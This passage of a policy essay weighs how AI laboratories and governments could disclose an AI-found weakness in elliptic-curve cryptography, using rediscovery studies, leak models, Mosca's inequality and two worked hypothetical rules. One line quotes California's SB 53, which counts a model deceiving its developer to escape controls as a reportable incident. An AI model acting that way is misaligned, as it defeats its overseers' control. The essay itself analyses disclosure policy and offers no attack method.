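The two studies differ mainly because they asked different questions. RAND asked how often the public found flaws that a skilled private group already knew about, and those flaws were probably harder to find than most. Herr and colleagues asked how often any two people reported the same flaw in popular programs that many bounty hunters were examining. Their count may be too low because it stops when the maker issues a patch and omits criminals, who do not file reports. It may also be too high because hunters follow each other to promising places, so their discoveries are not fully independent.

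Neither study measured how often one intelligence agency finds another's secrets, which is what the "nobody but us" judgement depends on. Ablon says the ideal would be to compare several private collections. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* observes that if rediscovery is rare enough and flaws last long enough, officials acting in good faith would seldom vote to disclose the ones the NSA holds.

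Mathematical weaknesses in cryptography differ from software bugs, which programmers keep adding and anyone can look for by running a tool that feeds a program random data until it crashes. Only a few mathematical problems support public-key cryptography, and until recently the search for weaknesses in them depended on a small number of specialists. Herr and colleagues found the lowest rediscovery rate in OpenSSL, where only two of 57 flaws had a second finder. But those flaws were coding mistakes, not mathematical weaknesses, and the records are poor. The records credit one finder for Heartbleed, although two teams found it within days of each other after it had gone unnoticed for years.

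### Two laboratories within two months

If the dates in the *New York Times* report that Tangermann summarised are right, OpenAI knew about the elliptic-curve weakness within about two months of Anthropic, unless Anthropic had known for much longer.

Suppose another laboratory takes two months on average to find such a weakness, and the chance of finding it stays the same every month until then. The probability that the first holder is still the only one who knows after *t* months is *e*^(−*t*/2), where *e* is about 2.718. This is 5% after six months and 0.25% after a year. An agency could not plan years of codebreaking around such a secret, and most organisations could not migrate before another laboratory found the weakness.

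One episode cannot establish that average. A gap of two months is consistent, at the usual 95% level, with any average from about two weeks to six and a half years. Even that range assumes that OpenAI had no hint, which is uncertain.

Better AI models may also explain the timing. Elliptic-curve cryptography had withstood human efforts to break it since the 1980s. If two companies then defeated it within weeks, it was probably because both had just built models that were good enough. In that case, the secret will last until somebody else applies a comparable model to the same problem.

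Anthropic and OpenAI noted that laboratories outside the United States are also doing research. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026) reported that researchers in Finland and China had used Chinese models to help find 63 weaknesses, 25 of them critical, in technologies meant to resist future computers. This shows that others are searching seriously, but not that they can defeat the mathematics of elliptic curves, which is a different task from finding flaws in a product.

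### How many people can keep a secret

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, set out to show that a hoax as large as a faked moon landing would have come out by now. In his model, every insider has the same small chance *p* of exposing the secret each year, on purpose or by accident. If *N* people know the secret for *t* years, the chance of exposure is approximately 1 − exp(−*N*·*t*·*p*). With 10,000 insiders, 30 years and a *p* of four in a million, that chance is about 70%.

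Grimes estimated *p*, the chance that any one insider exposes a secret in a given year, from three scandals. He assumed that each had at least an even chance of exposure by the time it came out. The estimate from PRISM, the NSA internet surveillance programme that Snowden revealed, was about four in a million, based on 30,000 insiders and six years. The estimate from the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated, was almost the same. The estimate from faulty forensic work at the FBI was 60 times higher. For a secret kept by 50 insiders over 30 years, the chance of exposure is 0.6% using the lowest estimate and 31% using the highest.

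Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, objects that three cases are far too few and that the numbers of insiders are guesswork. The PRISM figure covers everyone who worked at the NSA, including janitors. If only 300 people knew, each was about 100 times more likely to leak than Grimes calculated. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, points out that Grimes used only secrets that had come out, which overstates how likely people are to leak. Hagen also questions whether the cases fit the model, since the Tuskegee researchers published their work in medical journals and the FBI whistleblower had not taken part in the misconduct.

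The original paper also contained a calculus mistake. As insiders died, its curves showed a fall in the chance that the secret had already come out, but that chance can't fall over time. *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) replaced the faulty equation. The results for a constant number of insiders did not change.

Venona shows a more serious problem with using the model for codebreaking. If 100 people knew about the programme in 1948, even the highest estimate of *p* gives a 2.4% chance of a leak that year. Yet William Weisband, a Soviet agent, had watched the work since 1946. The model gives everyone the same chance of talking, but a recruited spy is almost certain to talk. It also covers only leaks that make a secret public, whereas an intelligence service that steals an attack will want to keep it secret too.

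### What silence gives away

In 1939 nuclear fission was one of the busiest subjects in physics, with about a hundred papers published that year. The following year American physicists agreed to hold back papers that might help Germany build a bomb. In early 1942 Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist serving in the air force, searched foreign journals in a library in Voronezh for reactions to his discovery that uranium sometimes splits without an outside trigger. He found none, and noticed that the leading Western researchers had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that they were secretly working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin urging a Soviet programme.

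Flerov's letter may not have made much difference, because Soviet spies had reported on British bomb research in 1941. But he reached the right conclusion without any secret information. The silence was revealing because so many people had published on the subject before.

AI companies could create the same kind of clue by being open about their results. The cryptographers who reviewed Anthropic's lattice papers want companies to report which methods their models have failed to break. If a company reports on ten methods every three months and then leaves one out, readers could guess that the missing method is weak. To hide which one it is, the company would also have to withhold its results on several sound methods, and cryptographers would lose the evidence they had asked for.

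Repairs can also give clues to a secret. BagheeraAltered wrote on December 7 that on March 15, 2027, Chrome will stop trusting P-256 keys held by the organisations that vouch for websites. This points to one curve more clearly than the NSA's list did, although Google's engineers may have been reacting to the same rumours as everyone else.

People can also read too much into such behaviour. The NSA dropped P-256 from its list of approved methods in 2015, which leads Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, to suspect that the agency has known of the weakness for at least 11 years. If Wang is right, rediscovery took far longer than two months. But the NSA dropped AES with 128-bit keys at the same time, and cryptographers do not think that method is broken. The agency may only have been raising its minimum standard for everything.

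### The secrets nobody can count

Every secret in the comparison table has come out, at least in part. If GCHQ made another discovery in the 1970s that nobody has found or revealed, the table cannot include it. The philosopher David Coady, whom Hagen cites, similarly points out that nobody can give an example of a conspiracy that is still secret, however many there are.

This can distort an average badly. Suppose three of five secrets came out after one, two and three years, and the other two are still secret after nine. Someone who knows only about the first three will calculate an average life of two years, but dividing the 24 years of secrecy for all five by the three exposures gives an estimate of eight. RAND could make this kind of correction because its data included flaws that were still secret, which made up more than half of the total, according to Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits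 Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*. For mathematical secrets, only the agencies have a list that includes the ones still secret.

Because some rediscoveries stay hidden, the public record tends to overstate how long one holder has a secret alone. If Soviet codebreakers worked out differential cryptanalysis in 1980 and said nothing, IBM and the NSA had it to themselves for about six years, not 15. The record also tends to understate how long secrets stay hidden from the public, and nobody knows how large either error is.

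### How long is long enough

A secret attack has to be kept from hostile parties only until people have replaced the weak method and their old messages no longer matter. Mosca's inequality is based on this condition. It states that data are at risk if the time they must stay secret (*x*) plus the time needed to migrate (*y*) exceeds the time until an attack (*z*).

Mosca (2017), in *Update on the quantum threat and mitigation timelines and managing quantum risk*, adds that if *y* alone exceeds *z*, systems will fail before their replacements are ready, with no quick fix. He also warns that a rushed migration leads to vulnerable systems.

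Secrecy periods and migration times vary greatly between industries. *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026) estimates that payment data must stay secret for about 5 to 10 years, and that a cloud-based payment system can migrate in a few months to two years. Even at the top of both ranges, a payment company would be safe from an attack more than 12 years away. Industrial equipment can take 10 to 20 years or more to migrate, and some American government secrets must stay secret for 25, 50 or 75 years.

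*On the Practical Feasibility of Harvest-Now, Decrypt-Later Attacks* (2026) calls the inequality "deliberately abstract" because it leaves out what the attacker has to spend. The inequality also treats a system that uses a new key for every connection like one where a single key opens the whole archive. *Cost of Delay for Post-Quantum Migration* (2026) describes another disagreement, over whether intercepting an encrypted message counts as harm when it happens or only when somebody reads the message.

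Mosca was thinking mainly of quantum computers, for which *z* depends on how fast engineers can build one. When an attack already exists, *z* depends on how long its holders can keep it secret. If they can do so for only a few months, migration comes too late to protect long-lived secrets that adversaries have already recorded.

A public warning makes people migrate faster, but rivals also learn from it that there is something to find. To use invented figures, a warning might cut the time rivals need to find an attack from four years to one.

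| System | Warning? | Years to migrate | Years until rivals have the attack | Years in use while rivals can attack it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web browsers | No | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Web browsers | Yes | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Factory equipment | No | 15 | 4 | 11 |
| Factory equipment | Yes | 13 | 1 | 12 |

The warning closes the gap for browsers, because their makers can update them quickly. It leaves the factories worse off, because it saves their owners two years on the migration but saves their attackers three.

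## Who should be told first, and under what rules

A warning helps people who can replace a weak method quickly, but it may hurt those who can't, because attackers hear it too. The best order of disclosure therefore depends on what each group could do with the information and on how far the group can be trusted, since some of the people best able to understand an attack would want to use it.

### What each detail is worth

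Peter Swire, an American law professor, proposed a test in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004) that compares how much a disclosure helps defenders with how much it helps attackers. Secrecy helps most when attackers meet a defence only once. A pit hidden under leaves may catch the first intruder, but afterwards everyone knows where it is. Secrecy protects a popular program much less, because attackers can probe it repeatedly and share what they learn.

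Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe applied similar reasoning to AI research in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020). Publication does less harm if attackers would soon have learned the same thing anyway, or lack the skill to use it. It does more good if many people will work on a defence, a good defence exists and users can adopt it easily. They warned against applying the customs of software security to fields where fixes are harder to make and distribute. The replacement for current encryption already exists, but installing it everywhere takes years.

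These tests give different answers for different parts of the same finding.

| Detail | Value to defenders | Value to attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Some method is weak | A reason to hurry, but no way to set priorities | A reason to start searching |
| Which method is weak | A list of what to replace first | A place to search |
| Roughly what an attack costs | A way to judge which keys and data are in danger | A way to judge whether the search is worth the money |
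| How the attack works | A chance to check it and find its limits | The ability to use it |

Hospitals don't need the attack itself, which is what a hostile government would most want. A rule could therefore call for naming the weak method early and releasing the attack much later. In early December 2026, officials confirmed only that some method was weak, and everyone else tried to guess which one.

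Withholding the attack does not remove every danger, because people already know that AI models can find such attacks. In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes data hazards, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus, from idea hazards, where a general idea is enough to help someone do harm. The steps of an attack on a cipher are a data hazard, while the knowledge that AI models can find such attacks is an idea hazard.

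### Should laboratories look for these weaknesses at all?

The best argument for the pause that the NSA reportedly requested is that an attack can't be stolen before someone finds it. In *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused*, Mowshowitz (2026) estimates that stopping this work at the three leading companies gains between a few months and a year or two. Nic Carter, an investor whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects Chinese models with downloadable weights to make the same discoveries six to nine months later. Mowshowitz guesses it will take them about 12 months.

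During that time, defenders would not know what was about to fail. If a foreign laboratory found an attack after a year and kept quiet, the owners of vulnerable systems would have spent the year migrating at their usual pace. Meanwhile, AI models would keep getting better at mathematics. Anyone who resumed the search, or stole a model and ran the search with it, might find several weaknesses in quick succession.

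*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) distinguishes caution about disclosure from slowing discovery. Goldwasser accepts that defenders may need time before an attack becomes public, and welcomes closer coordination between laboratories, security agencies and cryptographers. But she argues that nobody can confine mathematical discoveries to one country or a handful of companies, so slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries. She discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, though her argument does not depend on this.

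Stopping the search would also make it harder to test the replacements. Altman, quoted by Mowshowitz, pointed out that designers make a new method resistant by looking for attacks on it, and that those attacks may also work on older methods. A laboratory studying post-quantum encryption could therefore accidentally find weaknesses it had agreed not to look for. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Cryptography researchers form new group amid rising speculation* that Vinod Vaikuntanathan, who hosted Anthropic's November briefing at MIT, asked researchers to test existing systems with advanced AI before attackers did.

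Democracy Now!'s *NSA Push to Nationalize AI Encryption Research Is Dangerous Threat to Speech* (2026) reports that the proposed limits would reach beyond the companies and cut off academics' access to AI tools for encryption research, leaving the work to the NSA and researchers it approves. That would exclude many of the people who test public standards, while foreign agencies kept their own tools.

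The NSA denies that it slows technology down and says it is advancing research that helps national security, so it may want the work to continue under its supervision. A short pause is reasonable while a company secures its models and decides whom to brief, but a long pause makes sense only if rivals stop too, and the NSA cannot make a Chinese laboratory stop.

### A codebreaking agency

Altman thinks the government is right to claim these decisions. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI's Altman says US government to oversee cryptography*, reports that he was referring to who gets access, the order of events, how companies roll out changes and how experts verify new algorithms. Mowshowitz agrees, arguing that somebody has to decide and that the government is by far the best equipped. He also quotes Axios, which described the NSA as the only federal agency with the skills and staff to handle an unexpected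 encryption crisis.

An intelligence agency may also be able to learn whether a foreign government is already using the attack, which no browser company or standards body can do. That information could settle whether to keep the attack secret, because there is little point in hiding it from rivals who already have it.

But the agency that checks the attack may want to use it. The NSA pressed for a shorter DES key and almost certainly put a back door in Dual_EC. *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (Castro 2026), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, adds the Clipper chip to this history. The Clinton administration proposed the chip in 1993 to encrypt communications while government agencies held copies of the keys.

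Each Clipper message carried a field, protected by a 16-bit checksum, that helped investigators find the right key. Matt Blaze showed in 1994 that a user could generate random fields until the chip accepted one, which would take about 65,000 attempts, and then encrypt a message that investigators could not open. An outsider had found a serious flaw in a system that the government's own experts had designed, and the government eventually dropped the plan.

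The NSA warned the public in December 2026, and according to Axios, it did so sooner than even the companies expected. This is evidence that the agency sometimes puts defence first, but weaker evidence of how often, because outsiders never see the weaknesses it keeps secret. Soghoian describes the government's process for weighing secrecy against safety as biased.

Altman's argument combines the power to check an attack early with the power to decide how long a hospital must wait to be told about it, but a rule could separate them. The NSA's expertise is a good reason to give it the first power, but not the second. OpenAI may also like the arrangement because a company is harder to blame for a bad decision if it left that decision to officials.

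### A civilian standards body

Soghoian wants officials to brief cryptographers and let them talk, with NIST rather than the NSA speaking for the government. NIST would gain nothing from reading foreign messages, and it can withdraw a weak standard. People outside the United States would also listen to NIST. *On the Subversion of NIST by the NSA* summarises research by Nadiya Kostyuk and Susan Landau (2022), who describe NIST as the world's main source of cryptographic standards in practice.

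The objection is that NIST has depended on the NSA from the start. According to Daniel Bernstein's history on the cr.yp.to blog (2022), NIST's predecessor asked the NSA for help in 1968, when it wanted a government encryption standard. Federal law still requires NIST to consult the NSA. If NIST cannot check an attack itself, it may repeat the NSA's judgement to people who trust NIST more than the NSA, as it did with Dual_EC. Kostyuk and Landau found that the Dual_EC scandal made some governments and companies more eager to write their own standards, and another such failure might persuade more of them to do so.

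More staff would help. In 2014, NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, a panel of outside advisers, concluded that NIST could take the NSA's advice but had to be able to assess it and reject it when necessary, and urged NIST to hire more cryptographers. NIST could also rely on outside reviewers for an independent check.

NIST could warn people about the attack without storing it. A small group could study the method while NIST announced which standards to stop using, in what order and by what date. This would suit NIST, which is used to working in public, and would give thieves less reason to break into it.

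### The people who can repair the system

Telling the makers of affected systems first is normal practice for software flaws, and it lets repairs start before most attackers know that anything is wrong. It is harder to decide how many companies to tell. Suppose, with invented figures, that ten companies can protect 80% of web connections, and that briefing a thousand more would protect another 10%. If each company has to tell 20 employees, briefing the extra thousand raises the number of people who know from 200 to more than 20,000, and by then it would be better to tell everyone.

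Large companies are also easier to brief than small ones. Soghoian notes that much of the world's encryption depends on volunteers and underfunded laboratories. A volunteer who maintains an encryption library may have no lawyer to read a confidentiality agreement and no secure place to keep a secret. But a flaw in the encryption method affects that library as much as it affects Google's.

Companies that receive a briefing gain an advantage over their competitors and could trade on it. They may also struggle to say anything useful in public. Cloudflare's chief executive told people not to ignore the December warning, then fell back on telling them to follow the NSA's guidelines. *Pointers to cryptographic analysis* (Shostack, 2026) describes those guidelines as not very clear.

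Makers of affected products can protect their users without knowing how the attack works. They need only the name of the weak method, a rough estimate of the attack's cost and a date by which the public will know about the weakness. Leaving out the details of the attack makes the briefing less dangerous if it leaks, and the date gives every company the same reason to hurry.

Sometimes users can protect themselves. Kitson reports that on December 6 the Ethereum Foundation advised people with money in Tornado Cash, a digital currency service, to withdraw it, citing a security alert about an elliptic curve called BN254. Users could act that day, without waiting for anyone to replace the curve, but only because the warning named the service.

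### Independent experts

Outside cryptographers can check a claim, and hopefully they have no product to sell and no interest in breaking into foreign networks. The CIRG offers to advise on how to disclose a break and warn those affected. Its review of Anthropic's lattice papers gave people a realistic view of the danger on the day the papers came out.

An AI company needs this help. Matthew Green argues in *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results* that AI models are even better at producing results that look real but mislead than at producing real ones. A computer-checked proof helps, but the computer checks only that the proof establishes the stated theorem. A human expert still has to check that the theorem accurately describes the cipher, because otherwise a correct proof may provide no evidence about whether the cipher is safe.

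Reviewers can sometimes confirm an attack without learning how it works. They create a new pair of keys, keep the secret one and send the laboratory only the public one. If the laboratory can tell them the secret key, the attack works. If a full-size test would take too much computing power, the laboratory can attack a series of smaller keys and let the reviewers see how the computing power needed grows with key size. If the laboratory has only an estimate of the computing power needed, it can use a zero-knowledge proof, as Google did in March. But somebody still has to see the method to judge whether others could soon make it work with less computing power.

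The experts have interests too. The CIRG's 21 members serve in a personal capacity, but the affiliations they list include Goldwasser's company, a firm that works on zero-knowledge proofs and a venture capital firm that invests in cryptocurrencies. These ties don't mean that any of them gave poor advice, but someone with a financial stake should not be the first to hear that Bitcoin's curve is weak. The group could publish its members' interests and exclude members from any review in which they have a conflict.

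Confidentiality is a bigger problem, because if the experts must stay silent until an agency releases them, the public cannot tell whether they agree with the official account. An agreement that expires on a fixed date would keep the attack secret during the review and then let the experts speak. It should also let them say at any time that they disagree with an official statement, as long as they do not explain the attack.

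### Foreign researchers and governments

American clearance rules would most hurt people who already know the secret, such as the foreign cryptographers in the Geo News story who might be barred from their own work. They would still know how an attack works after a government classified it, and some might take their next idea to a laboratory in another country. CIRG members at institutions in Singapore, Switzerland, Germany and France might also lose access.

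Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would freely do the research that Americans could not. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. Mowshowitz disputes this, noting that governments have restricted some mathematics for decades. Mowshowitz is right about the short term and Soghoian about the long term. Reuters' reporting suggests that a request from the NSA was enough to stop work at three American companies within weeks, but such a request cannot stop others from improving their models.

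Other governments have reasons to object to American agencies learning of an encryption weakness first. Their hospitals and banks use the same encryption, and they may learn of the weakness only after American agencies have had months to use it. But an allied government may also want to use the weakness. Castro points out that Britain, Australia and Canada have passed or considered laws to help officials reach private data, so telling their intelligence agencies would not guarantee that anyone repaired it.

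Other governments could also copy the American rule. China already expects companies to report software flaws within 48 hours. If every government demanded to see codebreaking results first, a company with researchers in three countries would have to give the same secret to three agencies. It would be less dangerous to tell allied cyber-defence agencies which cryptographic method to replace on the same day as domestic companies, and to let only the reviewers see the attack itself.

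### Everyone at once

In the 1990s many security researchers published software flaws in full because companies often ignored private reports. Publicity embarrassed the companies into fixing their products. Telling everyone at once also stops officials from choosing favourites and prevents anyone from trading on the news in advance.

The owners of factories and hospitals usually have good reasons for being slow to replace their equipment. Publishing a working attack would let a skilled attacker begin before they could replace it. Full publication is therefore a poor choice for a practical attack on encryption that people still use. It suits a result such as the seven-round attack on AES, which nobody can use against a real system.

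If an attack is practical, everyone could still learn the name of the weak method on the same day. This would be fair to small organisations and would end most of the guessing. It would also help rivals search for the attack, but they would probably guess the method anyway from clues in official advice.

### Who gets the final word

Suppose five laboratories find the same attack and publishing it would do serious harm. Each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging publication safe. The chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this problem the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). The risk grows with the number of people who can act alone, because a mistake by the most optimistic one decides the outcome for all of them.

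They recommend that people in this position discuss the decision, or defer to the group or an institution. This supports Altman's wish for a single decision, but it does not show that a codebreaking agency should make it.

Giving everyone a veto creates the opposite problem. If five bodies must all approve a public warning and each has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting, the chance that at least one blocks a needed warning is again 41%. A majority vote guards against both mistakes, because at least three of the five would have to be wrong at once, which happens less than 1% of the time.

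That figure depends on the voters making mistakes independently. If all five rely on one NSA briefing, they may all make the same mistake, so a panel should include people who have checked the attack themselves.

### Proposed schemes and existing laws

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien and colleagues, 2024) makes one of the most detailed proposals. Anyone who found evidence that an AI model had a dangerous ability would report it to a coordinator that the US government would set up or choose. The finder might be the model's developer, a government tester or an outside researcher. Some reports would be compulsory and others voluntary. The coordinator would sort them and pass the important ones to "defenders", meaning the agencies and companies able to investigate and respond.

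The scheme would give early warning of what a model can do. A company would report that its model had become good at attacking ciphers, perhaps before the model had found a weakness in any cipher people use. The private warnings that companies reportedly gave the NSA and CAISI in the summer of 2026 resemble such reports. But disclosing a finding requires more rules than reporting an ability, because someone must also decide when to name the weak cipher and when to publish the attack.

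*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes something similar for flaws in AI models themselves. Researchers would use a standard form, have legal protection if they acted in good faith, and report to a centre that could alert every affected company. The same centre could help with weaknesses that AI models find in other systems, since these also tend to affect many companies.

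Existing state laws would probably not require a company to report a discovery. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency office within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The law defines four kinds of incident:

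- someone gets at or steals the model's internal values, known as weights, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk results in actual harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to escape controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

If researchers deliberately find an attack on a cipher and store it securely, the discovery fits none of these. Large developers must also send the emergency office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. A company might mention codebreaking in a summary, but the law does not require it to report the finding itself. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has a shorter usual deadline of 72 hours, but that deadline is also for reporting incidents.

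This gap may be a good thing. A state emergency office is poorly suited to holding the details of an attack on the world's encryption, and a law that required companies to submit them would give spies another target. A law could instead require companies to tell a designated coordinator that they have a serious finding, and leave the technical details for a secure meeting.

### The choices any rule must make

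The NSA reportedly wants to see "significant" findings, but any rule needs a clearer trigger. It could list the cryptographic methods in wide use and cover any attack that cuts the computation needed to break one of them by a factor of at least a thousand. Anthropic's attack on HAWK would not qualify, because nobody used HAWK. Anthropic's lattice attack would not qualify either, because it takes more computation than earlier attacks at the sizes people use. A drop from 128 bits of security to 85 would easily qualify. Some dangerous results would narrowly miss the threshold, so laboratories should also be able to ask for advice about an attack that looks likely to improve.

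Separating attack from defence is harder. In 2013, a panel that President Obama appointed after the Snowden leaks, and that included Swire, recommended making the NSA's defensive branch a separate agency. The NSA instead merged its attack and defence staff more closely in 2016, though it set up a new cybersecurity directorate in 2019. Germany's information security office is separate from its foreign intelligence service, while Britain's NCSC is part of GCHQ. Separation reduces the temptation to delay a repair, but defenders may hear less about what foreign codebreakers can do.

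Time limits matter mostly because they determine what happens when officials do nothing. Inaction keeps a discovery secret if officials must approve a warning, but makes it public if they must vote to extend the secrecy. Software researchers usually allow 90 days before publishing a flaw. That would be far too short before publishing an attack on a cipher, but it is long enough to confirm the attack and prepare a warning that names the method.

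A rule also needs proof of when a laboratory made its discovery, because Anthropic and OpenAI would not publish their dates. The laboratory could add a random string to its draft, hash the result, and deposit the hash with several independent bodies. It could still wait a month before making the deposit, so an auditor would also need to see the dated records of the model's work.

The public should at least know which rule applies. Democracy Now! quotes Soghoian as saying the government should provide "much clearer information". Even when officials cannot yet name the weak method, they can say when they expect to name it, who has checked the attack and whether it affects the replacements. Saying whether the replacements were affected would have prevented much of the confusion on December 2.

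The next table shows two hypothetical rules. The agency rule resembles the NSA's reported proposal but adds the yearly review that the US government already applies to software flaws it withholds. The deadline rule combines a coordinator like O'Brien's with the fixed dates used in coordinated disclosure.

| Choice | Agency rule | Deadline rule |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A finding the company considers significant | An attack that makes a widely used method 1,000 times cheaper to break |
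| First to hear | A codebreaking agency | A coordinator, a cyber-defence agency, the standards body and outside reviewers |
| Who decides | The agency | A panel, by majority |
| Attack and defence | Together | Separate |
| Time limit | None, but a review each year | Method named after 3 months, attack published 2 years later, unless the panel votes to wait |
| Proof of date | Private records | A hash deposited on the first day |
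| Outside review | If the agency wants it | Always |
| What the public hears meanwhile | General advice to migrate | The weak method and a rough cost |

### One finding under both rules

The figures in this example are invented. On 1 March 2028, a laboratory's model finds a way to forge a widely used kind of digital signature for $20 million a key. Browser companies need six months after a briefing to stop accepting the old signatures, and hospitals need 18 months after the public warning. A foreign laboratory would find the attack on 1 January 2029 without a hint, or three months after a warning that names the method.

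| Date | Agency rule | Deadline rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March 2028 | The laboratory tells the agency | The laboratory tells the coordinator |
| 1 April 2028 | The agency confirms the attack and starts repairing classified systems | Reviewers confirm the attack, and browser companies start work |
| 1 June 2028 | The agency decides to keep the attack for spying | The public learns which method is weak |
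| 1 September 2028 | | The foreign laboratory finds the attack |
| 1 October 2028 | | Browsers are safe |
| 1 January 2029 | The foreign laboratory finds the attack | |
| 1 June 2029 | The yearly review leads to a warning that names the method | |
| 1 December 2029 | Browsers are safe | Hospitals are safe |
| 1 June 2030 | | The laboratory publishes the attack |
| 1 December 2030 | Hospitals are safe | |

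The two rules start to differ on 1 June 2028. Under the agency rule, the foreign laboratory can attack browsers for 11 months and hospitals for 23, compared with one month and 15 months under the deadline rule. The deadline rule does better here even though it helps the foreign laboratory find the attack four months sooner.

In exchange, the agency gives up a valuable way into foreign networks. Its own rule would have let it forge signatures to enter them for at least a year before the warning, while the deadline rule means its targets hear the warning at the same time as everyone else.

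The gap narrows if the foreign laboratory would need until 2031 to find the attack without a hint. Under the agency rule, the June 2029 warning would lead it to the attack that September, leaving browsers exposed for three months and hospitals for 15. Under the deadline rule, browsers would be exposed for only one month and hospitals again for 15. The agency rule still does no better, because it delays the warning without making anyone respond faster. But if rivals need at least 18 months to find the attack unaided, the agency can spend a year spying without lengthening the hospitals' exposure. An agency would have an incentive to believe that rivals need that long, and might believe it sincerely.

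Now suppose the attack decrypts messages instead of forging signatures. The agency rule leaves browsers using the weak method 14 months longer than the deadline rule does, and hospitals 12 months longer. A foreign government can record everything they send in that time and read it once it finds the attack, even if that takes until 2035. The extra delay therefore does harm even if that government is slow, unless the messages no longer matter by then. Medical records sent in 2029 probably still would.
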